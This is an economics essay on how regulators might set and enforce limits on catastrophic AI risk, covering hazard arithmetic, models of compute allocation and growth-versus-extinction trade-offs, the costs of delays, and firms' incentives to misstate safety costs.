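Dividing by 18 months sets the monthly limit too high if the limit works partly by slowing companies down, because the transition would then take longer. A monthly limit caps the total risk only if something else limits how long the dangerous period lasts. If the transition took 30 months, each company's risk would have to average 0.57% a month to keep the total at 40%. If three companies each ran a risk of 1% a month for 30 months, their combined cumulative hazard would be 0.9, or a 59% chance of catastrophe.

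The 40% is the risk level that the AI Futures Project thinks the US could reach by acting alone. The group does not argue that a 40% risk is acceptable. It would tighten the cap if China adopted similar rules and might relax it if China sped up. It treats staying ahead of China as a fixed requirement and sets the cap at the lowest risk it thinks that requirement allows, without comparing the value of going faster with the damage from a takeover. This approach is practical, since companies and governments would probably ignore a limit that nobody could meet. But under Britain's framework for industrial risk, a 40% chance of catastrophe would be far inside the unacceptable region, where an operator who can't reduce the risk has to stop.

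The AI Futures Project calls the threshold "enormously high" and contrasts it with aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. A month has about 730 hours, so a 1% monthly risk is roughly one in 73,000 per hour. That is about 14,000 times the aviation limit, for an outcome far worse than a plane crash. Over a year, the risk comes to about 11% per company, near the bottom of the range of risk that Redwood Research expects companies to take anyway. The AI Futures Project still thinks companies might find the cap extremely difficult to meet, because their models would be changing so quickly. It is highly uncertain about how fast AI will advance and how hard alignment will be. It also expects the early months to be safer than the later ones, so the maximum for any one month would have to be higher than the 1% average.

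The group has other caveats, several of them about measurement. The assessors have to be accurate, companies will put pressure on them, and a government could use subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked. A limit on near-term risk also gives companies little reason to fund long-term safety research. The event being assessed is hard to define too. An early sign of a takeover would be that a chief executive could no longer switch off the company's own data centre. By the time of a later sign, such as a billion deaths, there might be no government left to enforce the limit.

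Whether a company passes can also depend on how assessors combine their estimates. Suppose one assessor puts a company's monthly risk at 0.1% and another puts it at 10%. The ordinary average is about 5%, so the company fails. The geometric average, which forecasters sometimes use for estimates that differ by large factors, is exactly 1%, so the company passes.

Despite these problems, the group prefers a risk limit to fixed rules about compute because a company under a risk limit can reduce risk wherever the marginal cost is lowest. It might use a less efficient design that is easier to monitor, or withdraw one misaligned model instead of slowing all its research. Rules that fix compute shares gain most of their extra time early on, when the group thinks time is worth least.

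### The price of a guarantee

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds a mathematical model around this example. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, imagines a regulator who makes two promises. The hazard will never exceed a monthly ceiling, and no level of capability will arrive more than a year late, so that a rival can't take the lead. A lab divides its growing supply of compute among capability research, safety research and customers. The hazard rate at any moment is

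λ = (h + kF′)e^(−S)

Here h is the danger per month of running the current model, k is the danger of each unit of added capability, and F′ is how fast capability rises. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves the hazard. Without safety research, a slower lab takes the same dangerous steps and spends longer running dangerous models in between. Gan finds that if safety research achieves nothing, using one set of fixed compute shares to delay the final model by a year raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

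The results depend on how quickly safety research reduces the hazard, which nobody has measured. Gan works backwards from the AI Futures Project's example, assuming that the fall from 75% to 40% comes from a 12-month pause at the start, with 5% of compute going to safety research. To produce that fall, each month of research has to remove 8.3% of all later hazard, a rate Gan calls the fitted productivity. After 12 months, 36% of the later hazard is left, which reduces the cumulative hazard from 1.39 to 0.49. The pause itself adds 0.02, giving the 0.51 that corresponds to 40%. The fitted productivity is inferred from the forecasters' guesses, and actual safety research could be much more or less productive.

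In the fitted scenario, if the lab proceeds at full speed, three-quarters of the hazard comes in the last three months, when capability is rising fastest. Gan sets the ceiling at 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% per company. Without any safety knowledge, the danger of just running the final model would be 57 times the ceiling, so the lab has to halve it almost six times. If the lab puts all its compute into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. The lab has at most 30 months, including the original 18 and the permitted year of delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the fitted rate, no rule of any kind can keep the danger under the ceiling without exceeding the permitted delay.

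Gan also describes a strategy that does keep them, provided productivity is at least 69% of the fitted rate. The lab spends a year using all its compute for safety research. In that year its compute quadruples, so it can then repeat its original capability research with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. If productivity is between 57% and 69% of the fitted rate, the model doesn't show whether some other strategy would work.

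Customers get no service for 30 months under this strategy, and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. The five-year loss is fairly small because compute keeps growing and service returns to normal after month 30. If the regulator can rule out any productivity below the fitted rate, a less restrictive version is enough. The lab spends 7.5 months on safety research alone, then gives customers 38.9% of its compute while it catches up, and the five-year loss is 4.1%. Customers therefore lose almost 9 percentage points more when the regulator is unsure how well safety research works, even if the research turns out to work as well as fitted.

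Gan's results at the fitted productivity give several points on a safety-capability curve.

| Policy | Five-year services lost | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0% | 75% |
| Cheapest policy that meets the ceiling | 4.1% | 8% |
| A year of safety research, then the usual 5% share | 4.7% | 9% |
| A year of safety research, then all spare compute | 13% | 2% |

The third policy loses more services than the second and leaves more risk, so a regulator would discard it. It also exceeds the ceiling. Moving from full speed to the alternative that loses the fewest services reduces services by about 0.06% for each percentage point of risk removed. Moving from there to the safest policy reduces them by about 1.5% per point, roughly 24 times as much.

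Gan does not convert services into risk, so the model shows how much service must be given up for each guarantee but can't determine which guarantee a regulator should require. The service figures also don't account for the chance that a catastrophe leaves no customers.

All the inputs are judgements. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 5% to 10%, far below the scenario's 75%. When he reran the scenario with lower figures, he lowered the ceiling in proportion, so the productivity requirements stayed the same. But if the full-speed risk were 5%, giving up 4.1% of services would remove less than 5 percentage points of risk instead of 67. Another important assumption is that safety knowledge from early models carries over to later ones. If half of it stops being useful as models improve, the strategy of learning first requires productivity above the fitted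 rate.

A ceiling on the hazard also makes the timetable uncertain. In one version of the rule, the lab slows down just enough to stay at the ceiling. That takes the full year of delay at the fitted productivity, but 25 months if safety research is half as productive and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Fixed compute shares set the dates but leave the risk uncertain. A hazard that stayed at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months would give a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly worse than going at full speed. The simulated risks are much lower because the hazard stays well below the ceiling most of the time. A cap on cumulative hazard would limit the probability directly.

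### Doing the safety research early

The timing of safety research changes how much risk it removes. In Gan's fitted scenario, a month's pause at the start lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.117. Later pauses help less, and after month 15.9 a pause increases the risk, because the lab is already running a dangerous model and little future hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. Waiting can be better if stronger models make safety research more productive. When Gan assumes that productivity triples over the period and that half of the early knowledge fades, the best time for a year-long pause moves to month 9.2. However, at the scenario's ceiling, a lab that waited that long to pause would break its monthly promise.

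A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), lets the regulator take compute for safety research from customers or from capability research, with a limit on how much service customers lose. If the compute comes from customers, the lab should do more of the safety research early, because early knowledge protects all later development and compute becomes more valuable to customers as the models improve. Suppose customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. Early safety research then cuts the risk from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Both results are within one percentage point of those achieved by the best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research.

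A lab can minimize the cost of additional safety compute by comparing the marginal costs of taking it from capability research and from customers. Taking it from capability research gives the lab more time to learn before each new level of capability, but also delays the day when the lab finishes that research and can turn the compute over to customers. If customers would then get more than 63.5% of all compute, the delay makes customers the cheaper source for the next unit of safety compute. Below that share, capability research is cheaper. One frontier lab's 2026 accounts show at least 73% of its compute spending going to things other than paying customers. Gan finds that with so much compute in research, capability research is the cheaper source even if customers could later use all the compute it releases.

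### How much risk growth could justify

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, works out how much catastrophic risk a given benefit is worth, which Gan does not. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he supposes that advanced AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society can use the AI for as long as it likes and then stop, keeping the higher income. Jones chose both numbers for illustration.

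The best time to stop follows from the usual marginal comparison. One more year raises consumption by a proportion g and risks everyone's life with probability δ. If v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, society should continue until

v = g/δ

With these numbers, g/δ is 10. Jones puts v at about 6 for the average American today, based on a year of life being worth $250,000 and consumption of about $40,000. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises, and society should stop when it reaches 10.

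How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists call the curvature of utility and often measure with a number γ. With γ = 1, doubling someone's income adds the same amount of wellbeing whether the person is rich or poor. With γ = 2 or more, wellbeing has an upper limit, however much people consume.

| Curvature (γ) | Consumption when society stops | Years of AI-driven growth | Total risk of extinction accepted | One-off risk worth taking for infinite consumption |
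|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% | Anything short of certain extinction |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% | 2.6% |

When γ = 1, v rises with the logarithm of consumption. Raising v from 6 to 10 requires consumption to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. The risk accumulated over those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. When γ = 2, v rises linearly with consumption, so a 57% increase in consumption is enough. The last column comes from a second model, in which society takes the whole risk at once. When wellbeing has an upper limit, even infinite wealth is worth only a small risk of extinction.

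A threshold from this model could therefore be 33% or 2%, depending on a number that no test of an AI system can measure. The answer is just as sensitive to the yearly risk. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, which is below today's value of 6, so society should not use the AI at all, whatever the curvature.

Longer lives change the result more than higher incomes do. Assuming 10% growth rather than infinite consumption, if AI also halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable one-off risk would rise from 4.9% to 29% with γ = 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% with γ = 3. Years of life gained and years of life risked are in the same units, so the benefit doesn't shrink as people get richer. Redwood Research likewise found it convenient to compare one catastrophe with another because both are measured in the same units.

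Jones's model leaves out some considerations that would make a regulator more cautious. It treats a 10% chance of human extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people think extinction is worse. It also has no option to wait while safety research lowers the risk. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* adds a choice of how long to pause. In August 2025, its author found that the original code had settled on a local optimum instead of the best overall answer. The corrected code gives a pause as the best choice in some cases where the original did not.

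People also differ in how they value extra consumption, so no single γ represents everyone. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), Jones observes that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person. Poorer people may also accept more risk, since extra income matters more to them. Jones cautions that his results are not predictions or recommendations.

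### How much to spend on reducing the risk

A society that has decided to build advanced AI can still ask how much to spend on making it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the $10 million value that US agencies place on preventing one death. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

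In the baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of the next decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones calculates that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which would leave a risk of 0.67%. Jones assigns no value to future generations in this calculation. The first 1% of GDP lowers the risk by about 0.033 percentage points, but the sixteenth lowers it by only about 0.012.

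Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The best amount for society to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in one-third, usually because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. If the baseline risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the best amount would be zero. As with Gan's model, the most useful evidence would be about how much risk a given amount of safety work removes. Jones's model fixes the curvature at 2 and takes the value of life from existing policy, so it avoids some of the disagreement in Jones's earlier work.

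Jones's value of life gives a rough price for Gan's last and most expensive step, which cuts the risk from 8% to 2%. If a loss of control killed everyone and the usual value of life applied to such a large risk, that cut would be worth about $600,000 per person, or seven years of GDP. The step loses 8.9% of five years of AI services. Those services would have to average about 16 times the size of today's whole economy before the loss outweighed the benefit. On these assumptions, the safest policy in the table would be the regulator's best choice by a wide margin. Lost services would hardly affect the decision, and the main constraints would be the rival's progress and the productivity of safety research.

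### When the tail is too fat

Jones's totals are finite because he treats human extinction as a finite loss. Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, argued in 2009 that cost-benefit analysis can fail altogether when extreme losses are not rare enough. He was writing about climate change, but the mathematics also applies to other catastrophic risks.

Suppose γ is 2, so an extra unit of consumption becomes 100 times as valuable each time consumption falls to a tenth of its previous level. If each further tenfold loss is a thousand times less likely than the one before, it adds a tenth as much as the previous one to the expected value of an extra unit, and the total is finite. If each further loss is only ten times less likely, it adds ten times as much as the previous one, and the total is infinite. Statisticians call distributions of the second kind fat-tailed. Weitzman showed that they can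 arise from too little data alone, because someone who is unsure how widely outcomes vary should give extreme ones much more weight than a normal curve does. Taken literally, his result means that people today should give up almost everything to have slightly more in the worst case.

AI takeover has no past cases, so analysts have to judge the shape of the loss distribution's tail. Two of them could agree about every observed outcome and still disagree about whether the expected loss is finite.

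William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, replied that the result holds only under special conditions. It requires the value of an extra unit of consumption to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. People would then pay any amount to avoid the tiniest chance of ruin, which they don't. He also argued that society can learn and change course. That is reasonable for a warming climate, but an irreversible AI takeover might leave nobody able to do so. Robert Pindyck of MIT added that if the possible loss has a limit, a thin-tailed distribution can justify as strict a policy as a fat-tailed one. He also noted that the world faces several potential catastrophes and can't spend everything on each.

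These replies show that a limit on the loss is needed, but they don't provide one. Weitzman himself accepted that a limit resembling the value of a statistical life would make the sums finite, but warned that the answer would then depend heavily on where the analyst set it. Jones runs into the same difficulty when he gives more and more weight to future generations. If AI does not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk of extinction then falls towards zero, even if the reward is infinite consumption.

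A regulator can still rank safeguards without estimating the loss from extinction. If two safeguards cost the same and one removes twice as much hazard, that one is the better purchase however large the loss would be.

### A six-week delay

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his announcement of 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading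 US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that the AI Futures Project considers the essay that contained the announcement a step in the right direction but wants a much bigger slowdown. The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, the group would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing.

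A six-week delay may set progress back by less than six weeks, because a company that postpones one stage of training can keep looking for better methods in the meantime. In Gan's fitted scenario, a complete six-week halt to capability research at the start would lower a 75% risk of catastrophe by about 4 percentage points, and a one-week halt would lower it by about 0.7 points. These figures are for a lab that has already automated its coding, so they give only a sense of scale. If a six-week delay postponed dangerous capabilities by only one week, a regulator who counted all six would overstate the benefit about sixfold and so greatly underestimate the marginal cost of safety.

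Lifland and Amodei also seem to disagree about how much risk a longer delay would remove. Lifland reads Amodei as believing that the right choices could make the risks very small with little help from international agreements. Lifland's group thinks this would take many years of slowing down, far longer than the US lead over China allows. Gan notes that Amodei has argued that safety researchers can achieve far more with current models than they could a few years earlier. A year's delay could therefore reduce risk a great deal if Amodei is right, but much less if Lifland is right, which would raise the marginal cost of each percentage point of safety.

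Postponing dangerous capabilities is also only part of the delay's benefit. Anthropic wanted time to improve security and alignment, and a model whose weights are harder to steal is safer even if it arrives on the original date. To calculate the delay's cost per unit of risk removed, a regulator would need to estimate how much risk both the postponement and the improvements removed, and how much revenue and research progress Anthropic gave up.

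## Incentives to misstate the cost of safety

Anthropic knows far better than any regulator how much revenue and research progress it would lose from a six-week delay. The same is true of most safeguards, so a regulator who sets a limit from the marginal cost of safety will usually depend on figures from the company that has to obey the limit. If the regulator allows a looser limit when the cost is high, the company gains by reporting a high cost.

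In the running example, each harm is valued at £5,000 and the disproportion factor is 3, so the cut-off is £15,000 per harm avoided. Tightening the threshold from 5 to 2 harms per million requests costs £10,000 per harm avoided, so the threshold is set at 2. If the developer reports double its true costs, the same step appears to cost £20,000 per harm avoided, and the threshold goes back to 5. For every million requests, the developer and its users then keep another £30,000 of value, and three more people suffer harm.

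Multiplying the reported costs by m has the same effect as dividing the disproportion factor by m. A regulator who suspects exaggeration could raise the factor to compensate, but this would penalise companies that report accurately. Suppose the regulator expects companies to report five times the true cost and raises the factor from 3 to 15. A company that reports accurately would then have to tighten its limit to 1 and give up £40,000 to avoid the last harm, so it would probably exaggerate the next time.

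A company that does not look for a better safeguard can overstate the cost of safety without lying. If Anthropic had stopped at its prototype filters, an accurate report of their refusals would have overstated the number needed by a factor of about 25. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company stopped early on purpose or made an honest measurement error.

### Predicted and actual costs

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared governments' cost predictions with actual costs for 28 rules, mostly American ones on pollution and workplace safety. The predicted total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for 3.

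Those predictions came from regulators, and industry's own predictions seem to have been worse. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011), a paper by an EPA economist, describes a study of twelve rules that concentrated on industry estimates. All twelve estimates were too high, and eleven were more than double the later figure. The doubled costs in the running example are therefore quite realistic.

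Deliberate exaggeration is only one possible reason that cost estimates are too high. An earlier draft of the 28-rule study, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), discusses several others. Companies don't want to spend money working out the cheapest way to meet a rule that may never take effect, so they quote the price of equipment they can buy off the shelf. Regulators sometimes estimate the highest plausible cost on purpose, because a court may ask them to show that companies can comply. Regulators also tend to soften a rule just before issuing it and don't always update the estimate.

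People also find cheaper methods once they have to. When American officials considered a strict limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle, they expected that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. After the limit took effect, farmers adapted and had to destroy only three cows.

Another reason is that only underestimates get corrected. When a regulator's estimate is too low, companies complain and the regulator raises it, but nobody has much reason to point out an estimate that is too high. The problem would probably be worse for AI, because outsiders who have never run a company's unreleased models may not be able to tell that an estimate is too high.

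The count of 14 overestimates to 3 underestimates makes the record look worse than it is for the marginal-cost method, which uses the cost per unit of harm avoided rather than the total. Harrington and colleagues found that unit cost estimates for rules from the EPA and OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, were often accurate, and that the errors went in each direction about equally often. Estimates of total cost were frequently too high because the rules achieved less than expected. Steel companies, for example, spent far less on OSHA's coke-oven standard than the agency had predicted, largely because many of them did not fully comply.

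Some estimates of unit cost were much too low. The EPA correctly predicted which pesticides farmers would switch to after it banned aldicarb, but the substitutes worked far less well than it had assumed, and it later allowed aldicarb again in some places. In its vehicle inspection programme, repairs reduced emissions far less than predicted and cost slightly more. A rule requiring an extra brake light on cars, which was outside the sample, cost about twice the forecast. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by assuming that a filter will work as well against real attackers as it did in tests.

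Simpson argues that frequent overestimates don't prove bias. Suppose a type of rule costs £50 million nine times out of ten and £550 million the other time. The average is £100 million, so a regulator who always predicts £100 million is right on average but too high 90% of the time. When Simpson tested the predictions for 18 rules, he could not rule out that they were right on average, although individual predictions ranged from about a fifth of the actual cost to eleven times it. A 2005 government review found 16 predictions too high, 12 too low and 12 about right.

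Studies that compare a rule's predicted cost with its actual cost cannot include rules that governments dropped because the predicted cost was too high. If companies exaggerate costs to stop rules, the studies omit their most successful exaggerations.

The best-known overestimate is of the cost of cutting sulphur dioxide emissions, which cause acid rain. In 1990 the US government decided to cap emissions from power stations and let their owners trade allowances to emit. *The SO2 Allowance-Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990* (Chan, Stavins and colleagues, 2012) compares successive forecasts of the programme's cost in 2010. An industry association forecast $7.5 billion in 1989, and the EPA forecast $6.1 billion in 1990. By 1998, with the programme under way, two research organisations forecast $1.7 billion and $1.1 billion.

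Much of the fall came from cheaper coal transport and better engineering, and had little to do with anyone's honesty. Railway deregulation had made it cheap to bring low-sulphur coal east from Wyoming and Montana, and about half of the power station units in the first phase switched or blended fuels instead of relying on scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the exhaust. Engineers found they could mix in 40% low-sulphur coal, while forecasters had assumed 5%. Scrubbers also removed about 95% of the sulphur, not the 80–85% forecasters had expected.

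The size of the fall is easy to exaggerate too. People often said that the programme had cost a tenth of what industry predicted, comparing early figures of $1,000 to $2,000 per ton with an allowance price of about $100. Smith, Platt and Ellerman (1998), in *The cost of reducing utility SO2 emissions*, object that these figures measure different things. There was a temporary glut of allowances, and their price did not reflect what companies had already spent on equipment. The average cost was about $200 a ton, near the low end of the original forecasts. Someone checking an AI company's figures could make a similar mistake by comparing the company's forecast of average cost with the cost of running one more request through a filter it has already built.

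### When a better safeguard brings a stricter limit

A rule that tightens as safety gets cheaper also gives companies less reason to make it cheaper. Suppose the developer in the running example keeps all the value its model creates. With no safeguards, the model creates £485,000 of value per million requests, so a limit of 2 harms costs the developer £45,000.

One invention halves the value lost at every setting. The developer gains £22,500, and the threshold stays at 2 because tightening it to 1 would still cost £20,000, which is above the £15,000 cut-off. A better invention reduces every loss by two-thirds. Tightening the threshold to 1 now costs about £13,300, which is below the cut-off, so the developer has to do it. This leaves the developer only about £16,700 better off than before the invention, less than it would gain from the worse one.

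A developer can lose money by inventing a better safety measure. Suppose it invents a filter that lowers the cost of moving from 2 harms to 1, from £40,000 to £14,000, and changes nothing else. The regulator then tightens the limit to 1, and the developer has to spend £14,000 that it would not have spent without the filter. If the limit had been fixed at 1 from the start, the filter would have saved the developer £26,000.

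The incentive changes if a discovery tightens the limit for every company and the inventor owns the technique. Its competitors then have to buy the technique or meet the stricter limit at greater expense. Harrington and colleagues suggest this may explain why the chemical company du Pont took a seemingly enlightened view of the plan to phase out CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. Du Pont held patents on several promising substitutes. A company in that position might understate the cost of safety, because a strict limit would hurt its rivals more.

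Under a technology-forcing standard, by contrast, the regulator sets a limit that companies cannot yet meet at a reasonable cost, and leaves them to invent a way. The limit doesn't tighten when they succeed, so they keep whatever they save. OSHA's limit on vinyl chloride, a cancer-causing gas used to make plastic, is an encouraging example. Within a year of the rule, manufacturers had a new process that removed much more of the gas, and complying cost them only 20–25% of what OSHA had predicted.

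When OSHA set a limit on lead at work in 1978, it expected new smelting methods to reduce the lead in the air. But the only American smelter to use one of them went bankrupt in the mid-1980s, and another method was still "on the horizon" in 1995. Employers relied on respirators and hygiene instead, and lead levels in the air were still above the limit in 1994.

Harrington and colleagues also warn that the cost of complying with a rule can fall for reasons unrelated to the rule. Textile mills met a limit on cotton dust cheaply partly because foreign competition had forced them to modernise. An AI regulator who saw the computing cost of filters fall by a factor of twenty in a year might demand another twentyfold fall. If the cost didn't fall that far, the regulator would have to relax the requirement or stop companies from releasing models. Companies that expected the regulator to relax it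 would have little reason to try to meet it.

A regulator is more likely to succeed if it specifies how much harm to prevent and leaves the method open. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) argues that this flexibility generally lowers costs and makes a rule more robust to surprises.

### Costs to the company and costs to society

A company can report its costs accurately and still give the wrong figure, because those costs include business it loses to competitors. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which each company divides its computing power between safety and performance. A company's chance of winning is its share of the companies' total performance.

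Suppose two equal companies compete for a market worth £10 billion. Each has a 50% chance of winning it. If one of them adopts a safeguard that reduces its performance by 10%, its chance falls to

0.9 / (0.9 + 1) ≈ 47.4%

Adopting the safeguard alone costs a company about £263 million in expected profit, but its competitor gains the same amount, so society loses only the 10% of performance. If both companies adopt it, each has a 50% chance again and neither loses market position. A regulator considering an industry-wide rule should therefore leave out the £263 million and ask what the safeguard would cost if every company had to use it.

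The distinction is less useful if the regulator has no authority over some competitors. If only one of the two companies has to comply, it does lose the £263 million, and its government may care about that if the other company is foreign. But a company has a reason to claim that its foreign competitors will ignore every rule, so the regulator should check which competitors could take the company's customers.

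In Jensen and colleagues' model, the pressure to skimp on safety depends on how close the race is. Giving one company a large enough subsidy for computing power can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because that company no longer has to worry about its competitors. A small subsidy can have the opposite effect, and even subsidising the company that takes safety somewhat more seriously often increases the danger. These results come from solving the model numerically for chosen values, so they show what could happen, not how large a subsidy would be enough.

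### Two models of safety regulation

Companies also respond to safety rules by shifting safety work to each other. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it, for example for medical screening. Each can pay to make the product safer, and they share revenue that rises with its safety. The regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both.

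This example uses invented numbers and a fixed, equal split of the revenue. Each company earns 1 for every unit of safety in the finished product and pays the square of the number of units it adds. Without regulation, each adds half a unit, because any further safety would cost it more than that safety would earn.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Safety of the product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
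|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specialist's product must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Developer's model must reach 0.6 and specialist's product 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The second row shows the rule backfiring. Once the law requires the specialist to reach 0.9, the developer can stop spending on safety and leave it all to the specialist. The product becomes less safe than without the rule, and the specialist barely makes a profit. In this example, the rule backfires only if the required level is between 0.75 and 1, which the two companies were already exceeding. A stricter requirement would make the product safer.

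In the third row, the product is safer and both companies earn more. Neither company would have added 0.6 alone, because it would have paid the whole cost of the extra safety and received only half the revenue. A rule that binds both lets each rely on the other. If something similar happens in practice, companies could report that a rule is costly when it would make them money.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds no backfire in a more detailed model. In the model, several competing firms, such as travel agencies, rent a chatbot from one provider. When the chatbot makes a mistake, for example by giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears the cost. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for more safety training, and mistakes become rarer as training data grows.

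Competition generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency that makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and takes customers from the others, so part of its gain is their loss. The provider may spend too little, because it must bargain over its fees and receives only part of the benefit its spending creates. A minimum safety level for either side never reduces safety in this model, but a very strict one reduces profits, so agencies might stop using the chatbot or the provider might leave the market. Fines for accidents also increase spending on safety and reduce profits. Subsidies increase both safety spending and profits but need public money.

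Tsoy attributes the difference between the models partly to how the companies bargain. In Laufer and colleagues' model, they agree on how to share revenue before anyone invests, so the developer gets nothing extra for saving the specialist money. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests first and negotiates its fee afterwards. The provider can charge more for a safer chatbot because it saves the agencies work, even if the law would otherwise require them to do that work. A regulator worried about regulation backfiring could therefore start with the contracts between AI developers and their customers.

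Neither model shows how strict a limit should be. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that extra safety training costs money but never makes the chatbot less useful. Both models assume that the regulator can see how safe a product is and enforce the rule. A company that could misreport its safety or its costs might behave differently.

### Safeguards that satisfy outsiders

The marginal-cost method assumes that a developer chooses the safeguards that prevent the most harm for their cost. A developer that wants safety for its own sake will try to do this, and so will one whose safety staff can bargain for the measures they think best. But if the pressure for safety comes from politicians, journalists or customers, the developer has reason to choose whatever safeguards satisfy them.

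Suppose a company can spend £1 million on either a filter that refuses alarming-sounding questions, which would prevent 1 harm, or better monitoring of its internal systems, which would prevent 10. If the public can see the filter but not the monitoring, the company may well choose the filter. It can then truthfully report that its latest safeguard cost £1 million per harm prevented, although monitoring would have cost £100,000 per harm prevented. A regulator who took the reported figure as the marginal cost of safety would set the risk limit too loose.

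Raising the company's safety budget would do little good if the extra money also went to visible measures. Making the monitoring visible would help more, for instance by letting outside experts test it and publish the results. Outsiders may also do better to ask for safeguards they can check, even if a company that was sincerely trying could prevent slightly more harm with a different one. A company that installs a safeguard only to satisfy a regulator has little reason to make it work well.

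### Getting accurate figures

One remedy is to have someone else measure the cost, but it matters who pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. The researchers changed the arrangement for some plants to reward accuracy, and the auditors of those plants reported more truthfully. In the second year, their pay depended on how well their readings matched repeat measurements.

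The cost of AI safety is harder to measure than smoke from a chimney. Independent testers could check how many requests a filter blocks, but they would also have to judge whether a better filter would block fewer. Judging this takes computing power, access to the model and probably months of work. The people best qualified to do it may well have worked for the AI companies. Harrington and colleagues note that the EPA's contractors often hired former industry employees to make their cost estimates, so the estimates could have the same bias as industry's own.

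A regulator can also compare firms with each other. Caffera and Dubra (2006), in *Getting Polluters to Tell the Truth*, propose that the regulator ask every firm in an industry for its costs and set the strictest standard consistent with the answers. The regulator then inspects a firm that claimed the highest costs, and fines it if the inspection shows that it lied.

Suppose lowering the limit from 5 to 2 truly costs each of three AI developers £10,000 per harm. If two of them report £20,000 and one reports £10,000, the regulator uses the lowest figure and sets the limit at 2. The two that overstated their costs gain nothing and risk a fine. If all three report £20,000, the limit is 5, but any one of them can reduce its chance of inspection by reporting £19,000 instead. The others then have the same reason to report even less.

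When the limit changes smoothly with the reports, this undercutting can bring them down to the true cost, even with tiny fines. In the running example, it would stop just above £15,000, because the next cut would move the limit to 2 and cost each developer up to £30,000 per million requests. The expected fine would have to be larger than that to push the reports lower. Comparing reports also works only if the companies' true costs are similar, and frontier developers' models differ. There are also few of these developers, so they would find it fairly easy to agree on what to report.

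Larger fines could make up for rare inspections. If the developer in the example handles a billion requests a year, the looser limit is worth up to £30 million a year. If auditors catch one exaggeration in ten, the fine would have to exceed £300 million for each year of exaggeration. Auditors would also need to prove that the company knew its figure was too high, because fining every company whose costs turned out lower than it had reported would punish those that later invented something better. It would be fairer to fine companies for concealing results they already had, such as a test of a cheaper filter.

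Economists have also designed rules under which firms profit most by telling the truth. *On Imperfect Information and Optimal Pollution Control* (Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin, 1980) describes one that Evan Kwerel proposed in 1977. The regulator asks firms for their costs, then uses the reported costs to fix the number of tradable licences to pollute and the payment firms receive for any licences they hold but don't use.

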